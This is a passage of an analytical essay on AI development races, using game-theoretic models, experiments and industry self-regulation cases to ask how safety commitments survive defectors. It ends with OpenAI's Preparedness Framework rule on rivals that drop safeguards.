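
The companies divide a fixed benefit b in proportion to their speed, and the safe ones pay for precautions out of their share. With three companies, b = 4, s = 1.5 and c = 1, the payoffs are:

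| Safe companies | Each safe company | Each unsafe company | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | – | 1 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.71 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.50 | 3 |
| 0 | – | 1.33 | 4 |

The first defector gains 1.38. It saves 1 on precautions and takes 0.19 from each of the other two.

Under the same rule, if b is 30, each of the ten developers nets 2.0 when all are safe, as in the linear game. A lone defector then gains 2.29, more than three times the 0.7 it gains in the linear game, but each of the other nine loses only 0.14, compared with 0.3.

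These payoffs alone do not create a dilemma. Each of the three companies earns 1.33 if all are unsafe and only 0.33 if all are safe, because precautions cost money and don't increase the companies' shared benefit. A dilemma also requires the setback, which gives the companies a reason to want safety, and the prize, which makes speed valuable enough that they may give up safety anyway.

The round payoffs don't create a tipping point either. A safe company earns less as others defect, but so does an unsafe one. In the three-company race, switching to unsafe development gains a company 1.38 if both others are safe, 1.36 if one is and 1.33 if neither is. Losing ground to a defector is therefore not enough to make a company defect too.

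### What the prize and the setback add

In one of Han and colleagues' main examples, the prize is 10,000, the benefit per round is 4 and a safe company needs 100 rounds to finish. Averaged over those rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, so the payoffs from the rounds themselves hardly matter.

Suppose two companies race for a prize. A safe company that wins alone gets 1 per round, and if both are safe, each gets 0.5. An unsafe company finishes in two-thirds of the time, so winning alone is worth 1.5 per round to it, multiplied by its chance of avoiding a setback. A safe company that loses gets nothing, even if a setback then ruins the winner.

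| Risk of a setback | Both safe, each | Lone unsafe company | Both unsafe, each | Gain from defecting first | Gain from defecting second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.23 | −0.05 | 0.23 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.08 | −0.35 | 0.08 |

At a risk of 20 percent, both companies do better if both are unsafe, so there is no dilemma. At 50 percent, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. At 70 and 90 percent, it is a stag hunt, so a single defector is enough to end cooperation, whether it defects by mistake or because it underestimates the risk.

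Han and colleagues study a large population of companies that tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. They find two boundaries:

- Safe development is better for everyone if the setback risk is above 1 − 1/s.
- Safe development spreads through the population only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, the boundaries are risks of 33 and 78 percent. Between them, companies end up unsafe although all would earn more if all were safe. The upper boundary is also the risk above which a company would choose safety if it thought its rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe. At a risk of 70 percent, neither of two safe companies would gain by becoming unsafe, but a company that is this unsure of its rival does better by being unsafe.

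More competitors make it more tempting to defect first, because a safe company can expect only 1/N of the prize if all N finish together. By the same reasoning as in the table, a lone defector gains whenever the setback risk is below 1 − 1/(sN). With s = 1.5, that threshold is 67 percent for two companies and 93 percent for ten. In both cases, everyone would be better off if all companies stayed safe when the risk is above 33 percent.

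Retaliation may come too late to stop a defector from winning. Some companies in Han and colleagues' model begin safely and then copy their rival's previous move. If the rival defects in the first round, it gains a lead of half a step. Both then move at the same speed, so the company that copies never catches up and the defector wins the prize. Adding such companies therefore did not change the boundaries in a short race.

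Copying a rival works better when the prize is so distant that earnings in each round matter more. With two companies, each earns 1 per round if both are safe and 2 if both are unsafe, but a 60 percent risk of losing everything reduces the average unsafe earnings to 0.8. A defector whose rival copies it therefore soon earns less than if it had stayed safe. In the model, safe and copying companies took over long races at this level of risk, helped slightly by a small chance that an unsafe company would be caught and lose a round's earnings.

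### How people play the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a two-player version online. Their main analysis covers 338 people, who played in pairs as rival technology companies. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

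The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, or the two split the points if they tied. A winner could then lose all their earnings from the race in a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment.

Before collecting the data, the researchers preregistered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected people's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time at a maximum risk of 60 percent and 56.4 percent of the time at 90 percent. In the 10 percent treatment, which the researchers added later, they chose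 it 64.0 percent of the time, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

The rules may partly explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and one player always chooses Safe. The other expects the following number of points:

| Maximum risk | Always Safe | Unsafe once | Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 |
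| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 |

A single unsafe choice is enough to win the whole prize and carries only a ninth of the maximum risk, so it is a good choice in every treatment if the rival does not respond. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose Unsafe in more than half of all rounds. The gain from a single unsafe choice does not explain this unless they were trying to keep up with each other.

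When Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data, the clearest was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In one version of the analysis, a rival's unsafe choice multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 2.4, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent.

Some of this effect may be due to some pairs taking more risks than others throughout. In the full version of the main analysis, a rival's unsafe choice raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 90 percent among players who had just chosen Safe. In a preregistered type of regression that allowed for each pair's general tendency to choose Unsafe, the increase was only about a third and narrowly missed statistical significance.

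The evidence that falling behind leads people to make unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a step further ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated odds increased with being further ahead. Choosing Unsafe also puts a player ahead, so it is hard to separate the effect of position from the effect of being a risk-taker.

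The experiment isolates rivalry because a setback harmed only the winner who had taken the risk. Playing safe protected no one else, so safety was not a public good. The experiment also had only two players, so it cannot show how people respond when only one of several rivals defects. It does suggest that competitors may match each other's risks even when this endangers their own earnings.

Pham and colleagues had language models play races of two to five players. They found no common strategy, and unsafe play did not change steadily as groups grew from three to five. One model they tested for understanding recalled the rules almost perfectly but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time, so such simulations are weak evidence about how companies would behave.

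### When one disaster would ruin both firms

Fudenberg and Koh, whose paper responds to calls in 2026 to slow AI development, put the shared danger back into the race. Their model has the following parts:

1. Each of two firms chooses a development speed between 0, which is a pause, and 1, which is racing. It can change speed at any time. Its capability grows at whatever speed it has chosen.
2. The capability frontier is the capability of the firm that is ahead.
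3. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.
4. While the frontier is at or below the threshold, there is no risk. Above it, both firms face a hazard, meaning a chance of disaster per unit of time, which may increase as the frontier moves further ahead. A pause doesn't remove the hazard until the threshold has caught up.
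5. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β as its rival's capability grows, where α is greater than β. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

Suppose both firms start exactly at the safety threshold. If they pace, they advance at speed g and face no risk, and their profits grow at rate g(α − β). If they race, their profits grow faster, at rate α − β, but they face the hazard. Let r be the rate at which they discount future profits, and suppose the hazard is a constant λ above the threshold. Relative to current profits, the future is then worth

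1/(r − g(α − β)) if both pace

1/(r − (α − β) + λ) if both race

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if its denominator is no larger, which means

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The left-hand side is the danger both firms avoid by pacing, and the right-hand side is the profit growth they give up. If the hazard increases with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

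In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, so pacing together is better if the effective hazard is at least 0.5. But racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 1.0 here:

| Effective hazard | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.34 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Pacing |

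The two cutoffs differ because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its rival. In both cases its own capability grows less, but it suffers less from its rival's growth only if the rival slows down too. The gap between the cutoffs is therefore (1 − g)β, which depends on how much each firm's progress hurts the other. If β were zero, there would be no gap, and so no range in which a firm's best choice depends on whether it expects its rival to race.

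Faster safety work makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while the hazard stays at 0.9, the upper cutoff falls to 0.8 and racing is no longer an equilibrium. Greater danger and more patient firms also favour pacing.

### Defectors ahead and defectors behind

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. This does no harm, because the hazard depends only on the frontier. The leader can meanwhile pause or advance with the threshold, but either way it gives up its lead. Once the firms are level at the threshold, both pace.

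In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the leader is at the threshold, with a capability of 0.20, and the follower is at 0.10. The effective hazard is 0.9 and the threshold rises at speed 0.5. If the leader paces, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the follower then paces too, both firms avoid the danger permanently.

If the follower keeps racing instead, the leader must resume racing without its lead. Its payoff is then 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had never slowed down. In this example, giving a rival the chance to cooperate reduces the leader's payoff by only 1.5 percent. The leader would still rather race if it were certain its rival would never stop.

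A defector at the frontier is much more damaging. If two firms are level and one of them races, the frontier advances just as fast as if both did, so the other firm gains no safety by holding back. With a constant hazard of 0.9, it would get 0.26 by pacing against a rival that always races and 0.34 by racing too. It therefore has good reason to race, so a single defector can end the restraint.

The same logic suggests that if five of ten developers were level at the frontier and five were well behind, all five laggards could race for some time without adding to the danger. But as soon as one leader raced, the restraint of the other four would stop protecting anyone. The danger would therefore depend more on which developers defected than on how many.

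Whether a defection ends cooperation permanently also depends on how the other firm responds. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever after any departure, in which case a single defection ends cooperation for good. The same payoffs can also support a second pacing equilibrium, in which the firm that falls behind races to catch up, the leader may wait for it, and both can eventually return to pacing.

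Recovery is possible only if the frontier has not gone too far beyond the safety threshold. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, two firms that are level with each other pause only if the threshold can catch up within about 0.12 units of time. That distance is the tipping point, beyond which they would rather accept the danger than wait. One firm racing from the threshold can cross it alone after another 0.12 units of time, about a ninth of the average time until a disaster at that hazard.

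### Racing in secret

A developer's best model may exist for months before anyone outside the company can judge it. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming that a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed lag, L, until the firm deploys them. A defector can therefore race for time L before its rival notices. By the time the rival starts racing too, the defector is ahead by (1 − g)L, and it keeps this lead because both now move at full speed.

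If L is three months and g is 0.5, for example, the defector gains a lead equal to six weeks of full-speed development. The longer the lag, the larger the lead and the greater the temptation. Their condition gives the following limits for the example above, with a constant hazard:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can survive |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
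| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

At a hazard of 0.6, both firms do better by pacing together, but pacing fails if a firm can race undetected for even a short time. At 0.9, pacing can continue even if the rival takes almost seven times as long to find out. When the hazard is at least 1.0, the danger deters a firm from racing even if its rival never finds out. Racing remains a possible outcome at every detection lag, so openness makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

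Firms can shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators follow their internal research. This may matter more than the model implies, because the model assumes that a hidden AI system creates no risk before deployment. If an unreleased system can cause harm inside the company or after being stolen, a secret defector endangers others before they can respond.

### How long a lead would last

If laggards matter only once they catch up, a commitment among the leaders can survive without them for as long as the lead lasts. The gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, roughly measures this lead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo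 was 177.

Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests, but eight to ten months behind on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. The private tests may be a better guide to general ability, because a developer can't tune its model to them.

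If the leaders slow down, the lead lasts longer than these figures suggest only if they keep moving. Suppose the followers develop as fast as the leaders used to. The lead then lasts for its length at full speed, divided by the difference in speed:

| Lead at full speed | Leaders pause | Leaders continue at half speed | Leaders continue at 80 percent of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 15 months |
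| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 30 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 18 months | 45 months |

Leaders with a three-month lead could pause for three months, or halve their speed for six, without being overtaken. They could not do either for several years unless the strongest followers joined them. A short delay to test a model is therefore much less vulnerable to outsiders than a long slowdown.

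The followers may not keep up their speed if the leaders slow down, because some of their progress probably comes from using the leaders' published methods or learning from the answers of the leaders' models. But a commitment could also speed up developers that stayed outside it by attracting money and researchers to them.

The leaders may not be a fixed group either. When Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service in October 2026, before releasing the weights, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 55. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this was above leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each at 53, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. A developer three months behind the best model may already be level with most signatories of a commitment. These comparisons leave out models that companies have not released, so the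 true distance could be larger or smaller.

### When the number of defectors still matters

A follower can be dangerous before it reaches the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. This kind of harm depends on whether a model has the dangerous ability and who can use it, not on whether a more capable model exists elsewhere.

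In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a follower would add no risk. But if less capable developers can each cause a serious accident or enable an attack, their number matters again, as in the earlier example of ten careless developers, each with a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A developer's distance from the frontier is therefore a better guide to dangers that only the most advanced models pose than to dangers that many models share.

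The model also treats safety as a level of knowledge that protects every firm equally. In practice, a follower may have access to adequate safety methods but not use them. It could then be unsafe even if it is well behind the frontier and below the model's safety threshold. A developer's position shows how soon it could push the frontier forward, but not how carefully it handles its existing models.

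Having only two firms is another limitation, and a larger number could make cooperation both more valuable and more fragile. Suppose that each rival's progress reduces a firm's profits at a rate of 0.2, while α is still 2 and g is still 0.5. With n firms, racing together makes profits grow at a rate of α − 0.2(n − 1), so the same calculation as before gives these cutoffs:

| Firms at the frontier | Pacing together is better above | Racing is still an equilibrium up to |
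|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

When ten firms race, each loses most of the gain from its own progress to the progress of the others, so they would benefit from pacing together even if the hazard were low. But a firm that slows down alone still gives up just as much, so racing remains an equilibrium over the same range. When the hazard is between 0.1 and 1.0, all ten would be better off pacing, but one firm that races at the frontier could give the other nine a reason to race too.

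## Detecting, punishing and excluding defectors

Racing pays a developer only if nobody makes it pay for racing. A developer that considers only its own payoff will contribute if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from defecting

In the linear game with ten developers, a developer gains 0.7 by defecting. To deter defection, the penalty must exceed 1.4 if a defector has a 50 percent chance of getting caught, and 7 if the chance is 10 percent. A penalty of 7 is more than twice what the complete public good is worth to a developer. In the version with rivalry, a lone defector gains 2.29, so the penalty must exceed about 4.6 even with a 50 percent chance of detection.

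False accusations raise these figures. Suppose investigators catch half of all defectors but also penalise a tenth of the developers that comply. Complying then lowers the chance of a penalty by only 40 percentage points, so the penalty must exceed 1.75. Vague commitments make such mistakes more likely. Delay can also weaken deterrence, because a developer that hides its progress may have a lasting lead by the time anyone penalises it.

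### Penalties that weaken as defectors multiply

If a government imposes the same penalty on every defector it catches, a developer's decision to defect doesn't depend on how many others have defected. If the developers are identical, a large enough penalty deters all ten and a smaller one deters none, so there is no tipping point. Penalties that contributors impose work differently, because each defection leaves fewer developers to impose them.

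Suppose each contributor can cost a detected defector 0.25, for example by refusing to share research with it:

| Chance of detection | Other contributors needed to deter a developer | Defections the agreement survives |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | More than 9 | None, because defecting always pays |
| 40% | 8 | 1 |
| 50% | 6 | 3 |
| 80% | 4 | 5 |
| 100% | 3 | 6 |

When the chance of detection is 50 percent, a fourth defection causes the agreement to unravel. Six contributors remain, and if one of them quit, the other five could impose an expected penalty of only 0.625, which is less than the gain from quitting. Raising the chance of detection from 40 to 50 percent increases the number of defections the agreement can withstand from one to three.

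An outside enforcer with too few staff can also create a tipping point. Suppose it imposes a penalty of 2 but can pursue only one defector, chosen at random. A lone defector expects to lose 2, and each of two defectors expects to lose 1. A third would expect to lose only 0.67, which is less than it gains by defecting, so the agreement holds after one defection but unravels after two.

All these examples leave out the cost of punishing. If that cost is high, each contributor would rather leave punishment to the others, and punishment itself becomes a public good.

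### Voting out the bad apples

In *How many bad apples does it take to spoil the whole barrel?*, Kerr, Rumble and colleagues (2009) ran two studies to test how a person's cooperation depends on the number of likely "bad apples" in the group, and whether a threat to exclude uncooperative members would help. The threat stopped people from following the example of a few bad apples, but it could not overcome the effect of a large number, such as a majority. They add that exclusion threats may work better in smaller groups. That would favour an agreement among a handful of developers.

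Groups that can expel people often do. Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2005), in *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good*, put 96 students in Bonn into groups of six. Each group played ten rounds of the linear game with expulsion and ten without, and half the groups started with expulsion. Players received 10 tokens per round, and the marginal return was 0.6. In the rounds with expulsion, everyone saw what the others had given and could vote against one person. Three votes were enough to expel someone from a full group. An expelled player kept receiving 10 tokens per round but could no longer contribute to the public good or share in it.

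Contributions fell sharply when groups could not expel members. When they could, they expelled 33 of the 96 players, 16 of them in the first two rounds, and the remaining members soon gave more than 80 percent of their tokens. Even if expelled members are counted as giving nothing, contributions were still around 70 percent of the original group's maximum. Free riding increased again towards the end, when players had little left to lose from being expelled.

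Groups also earned more on average with expulsion than without it, though the evidence for this was weaker than the evidence on contributions. Maier-Rigaud and colleagues contrast this with earlier experiments in which players could pay to fine one another. Those fines raised contributions almost to the maximum, but the cost of punishing used up the gains.

Larger groups can use expulsion too. In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* by Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), groups of 16 voted on whom to expel, and contributions rose to nearly 100 percent.

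Expulsion was a strong penalty in Bonn because it cut the free rider off from the public good. When five members gave all their tokens and one gave nothing, the free rider earned 40 tokens and the others earned 30 each. If they expelled the free rider, its earnings fell to 10 while theirs stayed at 30. Free riding for a round gained a player only 4 tokens, so the threat of losing 30 in every later round was far more than enough to deter it.

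AI developers that expel a rival from a safety commitment can't cut it off from the main benefit, a lower risk of catastrophe. Expulsion hurts the rival only if it loses something else that comes with membership, such as access to shared incident reports or a reputation for care. Expelling a developer that partly complies could increase the risk if it then drops the precautions it was taking.

### Punishing only those who pledge

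A developer that never signed has no membership to lose. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, deliberately leave such developers unpunished. They add a pledge to the two-company race for a prize, in which unsafe companies move faster but risk a setback. The pledge takes effect only if both companies make it. A company can follow one of five strategies:

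| Strategy | Makes the pledge? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Safe pledger | Yes | Is safe if its rival also pledges, and unsafe otherwise |
| Punishing pledger | Yes | Does the same, and punishes a rival that breaks its pledge |
| False pledger | Yes | Is always unsafe |
| Safe non-pledger | No | Is always safe |
| Unsafe non-pledger | No | Is always unsafe |

Punishment slows the company that broke its pledge and may also slow the punisher. In a second version, an outside institution does the punishing instead of the pledgers.

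The outcome depends on the risk of a setback, and it changes at 33 and 78 percent, as in the race without pledges. Below 33 percent, unsafe non-pledgers take over. Between 33 and 78 percent, where companies would otherwise end up unsafe and worse off for it, pledgers who punish prevail at the lower risks and safe non-pledgers at the higher ones. Above 78 percent, safe non-pledgers prevail because the risk alone deters unsafe behavior.

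Han and colleagues compare the pledge with a rule that punishes every unsafe company. If punishment is effective and costs little, the rule also suppresses risk-taking when the risk is below 33 percent, which is beneficial in the model. The pledge avoids this because companies that want to take risks can decline to sign. However, the model includes only what companies earn, so a gamble that is profitable for them but endangers the public would also count as beneficial.

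Pledges depend on effective punishment. In one example, punishment cuts a false pledger's speed from 1.5 steps per round to 0.5. A punisher slowed from 1 step to 0.7 still wins the race, but one slowed by a full step stops moving, and the false pledger can win. False pledgers appear in the model when punishment is this inefficient.

Nobody punishes unsafe non-pledgers, but pledgers respond to them by being unsafe too. Suppose the risk of a setback is 60 percent and a safe company that wins alone gets 1 per round. An unsafe company gets 0.60 against a safe rival, but only 0.30 against an unsafe one. Two pledgers get 0.50 each. A non-pledger therefore can't exploit pledgers, and it does worse than pledgers that meet each other.

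This works for two companies because a pledger can be unsafe towards one rival and safe towards the next. A developer racing nine rivals at once can't treat them differently. If the pledge took effect only when all ten had made it, a single non-signatory would release the other nine, causing the collapse the condition was meant to prevent. Han and colleagues expect the same qualitative results with more companies, but leave pledges among larger groups to future work. In another version of their two-company model, pledgers stay safe whether or not their rival pledges, and levels of safety are similar. Pledges may therefore not need such a drastic response to outsiders, though a larger group might behave differently.

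### A pledge without penalties

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is an example of a voluntary commitment with many outsiders and almost no sanctions. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with an unfavourable view of the chemical industry rose from 40 percent in 1980 to 58 percent in 1990, and most of them did not distinguish between companies. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade group, created Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

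Members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to adopt Responsible Care's ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. Under the codes, companies had to keep reducing waste, for example, but could decide by how much. They assessed their own progress and sent the results to the association. It could expel persistent offenders, but one board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* found that it had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements.

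King and Lenox compared members with non-members using emissions data from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and accounted for each facility's size and type of production. Of the roughly 1,500 firms that appeared in their sample during the period, about 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Firms were more likely to belong if they were larger, were better known, focused on chemicals or polluted more than others in the same line of business.

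Large, well-known firms had the most to lose from the industry's poor reputation, so they had a reason to join even if others free-rode. Dirtier firms may have joined for the protection of a respectable name. Nash, writing about trade-association codes, points out that firms can get many of the collective benefits, such as lobbying, without joining.

In King and Lenox's main analysis, members reduced their emissions more slowly than similar non-members. The difference was no longer significant when they compared each firm only with itself over time, but that comparison relies on the few firms that joined or left. Members may also have looked dirtier at the start because they reported more accurately, which would leave them with less room to improve.

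The industry's total emissions fell by nearly 50 percent over the period. After 1990, non-members began to improve faster, while members kept improving at about the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the firms outside it, which would mean it put more pressure on them than on its own members.

Responsible Care did not unravel, even though about nine in ten firms stayed outside. Its members produced most of the industry's output, and more firms joined than left. But a signatory could keep its membership while making little effort, so it had no reason to leave. Signatories to an AI safety commitment could likewise all stay while quietly doing less, and counting departures would not reveal the decline.

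The trade group overhauled the programme in 2002 and made outside certification mandatory from 2005. According to the trade magazine Quality Digest, progress had levelled off in some areas and critics were calling for independent oversight. Regulations had also come to require more of what the programme covered. In 1988, 87 percent of the programme went beyond legal requirements, but by 2002 only 25 percent did.

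*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* compares emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and finds that certification had no discernible average effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, covers 1,136 facilities over the same years and finds no significant average effect on accidents.

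One possible explanation is that a certifier can confirm only that a company meets the code's requirements. If the code lets companies set their own targets, a company can pass with modest ones. Regulation may also have left less for the programme to add. For AI developers, this suggests that an audit achieves little unless the commitment defines what counts as a failure and its consequences.

US nuclear power companies had a stronger system, in which their association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, could pass its findings to the federal regulator. It did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite a study that credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents, although the industry also had fewer companies and less competition. They conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who can investigate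 a company without being its competitors. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports that effective programmes rely on pressure from governments or campaign groups, and often on third-party checks.

### Withholding something else

When members can't shut outsiders out of a public good, they can shut them out of something else. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, tested this idea with trade. Students played in groups of five, and each could contribute to a public good or defect. Without a link to trade, a player always earned 3 tokens more by defecting. If the group linked the two, contributors imposed tariffs on defectors, and defectors retaliated. Trade was worth more in some groups than in others. The payoffs in the linked games were:

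| Number of others who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-value trade: contribute | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| High-value trade: defect | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Low-value trade: contribute | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Low-value trade: defect | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

When trade is valuable, a group of five contributors can survive one defection, because each of the remaining four gets 17 by staying and 14 by quitting. A second defection gives the other three a reason to quit. When trade is less valuable, a single defection gives the remaining four a reason to quit, because each gets 11 by staying and 12 by quitting.

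Groups could vote four times on whether to link the games, and played five rounds after each vote. Under the unilateral rule, one vote for linkage was enough, and everyone could then contribute or defect. The multilateral rule required three votes when trade was valuable and four when it was not, and those who had voted for linkage had to contribute. Each of the four versions had twenty groups:

| Trade and voting rule | Groups linking after first vote | Contributions in those groups | Groups linking after last vote | Contributions in those groups |
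|---|---|---|---|---|
| High value, unilateral | 80% | 85% | 80% | 94% |
| High value, multilateral | 50% | 98% | 95% | 99% |
| Low value, unilateral | 100% | 58% | 75% | 72% |
| Low value, multilateral | 40% | 100% | 75% | 100% |

After the last vote, groups that had not linked the games contributed between 17 and 36 percent of the time. Linking therefore helped, but under the unilateral rule a lone player could start it before enough others were ready. Groups rarely recovered when this happened. After 15 of 18 failures, they either failed again after the next vote or gave up on linking. The multilateral rule made groups slower to start linking but almost guaranteed success once they did, partly because it obliged most players to contribute.

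Exclusion is less effective when outsiders can retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg show that if outsiders can't retaliate, exclusion can make joining worthwhile whatever the others do. If they can, exclusion can at best create a game with a tipping point, in which joining is worthwhile only when more than half of the other parties have joined.

In the ten-developer example, suppose that working with another developer is worth 0.2 to each of the two. If contributors work only with one another and defectors work with nobody, a developer needs four other contributors to make contributing worthwhile, so the agreement survives five defections. If defectors also work with one another, a developer needs seven other contributors, and the agreement survives only two defections. Even if working together were worth far more, the agreement could survive at most four, because after a fifth defection each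 remaining contributor would have four partners inside the agreement but could have five by leaving.

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer shows that exclusion can work outside the laboratory. It banned trade in ozone-depleting chemicals between members and non-members, and its minimum participation rule ensured that enough countries would be members when the ban began. Barrett and Dannenberg cite research showing that, because of the ban, early members' decisions to join led other countries to join too.

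### What could be withheld from an AI developer

The obvious things for AI signatories to withhold from outsiders are incident reports, testing tools and joint research, but an outsider loses only what it can't find or develop itself. Withholding safety information may also make the outsider more dangerous, and signatories would share the consequences. Withholding commercial benefits, such as a place in a joint product or a shared technical standard, is less risky for them.

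Customers and insurers can put pressure on developers without the signatories' help. A bank could refuse to buy a model that no outsider has tested, and an insurer could charge the model's developer more. Han and colleagues say that insurers, research funders and government programmes against deceptive business practices, among others, can indirectly enforce voluntary rules. Those government programmes can act against a signatory that misleads the public about keeping its commitment, but they have less power over a developer that never made one.

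Governments can make precautions a condition of their contracts. This partly solves the detection problem, since a developer isn't paid until it proves that it took the precautions. It is also fair to careful non-signatories, who can meet the condition without signing the commitment. But it gives developers with few government sales little incentive to comply.

Restricting access to chips could be the most powerful sanction, because it would slow a developer down directly, as punishment does in the pledge model. Most signatories don't control the supply, so they would need chipmakers, cloud companies or governments to restrict it, and the companies would lose sales by doing so. It would also be hard to sanction an outsider this way if it already has enough chips or has a supplier in another country.

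Publicity costs much less, and the improvement among non-members of Responsible Care suggests it may work on outsiders. It probably works best against companies the public knows. A developer that sells mainly to other businesses, or gives its models away, may not care much about bad press unless its customers or investors do.

Competition law restricts what signatories can do together. King and Lenox report that US antitrust rules often limit the penalties companies can impose for breaking a collective agreement, and that this was one reason the chemical association had so little control over its members. If leading developers agreed not to supply a smaller rival that had not signed, a court could see it as a boycott meant to keep a competitor out of the market, even if their motive was safety. An agreement to delay releases could also look like an agreement to restrict supply.

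A developer that decides alone whom to work with usually has more legal freedom than several that decide together, although a dominant company may face limits too. Signatories can also reduce the legal risk of a joint sanction by publishing objective criteria and letting an independent body apply them, or by asking governments for an explicit exemption. None of these steps guarantees that the sanction would be lawful, and its legality may differ between countries.

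These limits shift enforcement towards governments, insurers and customers, whose power to penalise a defector doesn't shrink each time a signatory leaves. A few departures therefore need not make the next one more attractive.

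## AI safety promises that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules on what they may or must do when competitors take fewer or more precautions than they do. Granovetter warned that thresholds are hard to know before people act, but these rules are a rare public statement of how a company expects to react.

### What OpenAI may do if a rival is careless

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High, such as one that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them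 during development.

Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, allows for a rival that develops or releases a model at either threshold without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires for that ability, on three conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.
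- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support this claim.

The chief executive, or a person they name, has the final say on safeguards. An internal advisory group makes recommendations but cannot block a decision. A board committee monitors the process, and the board can reverse the outcome.

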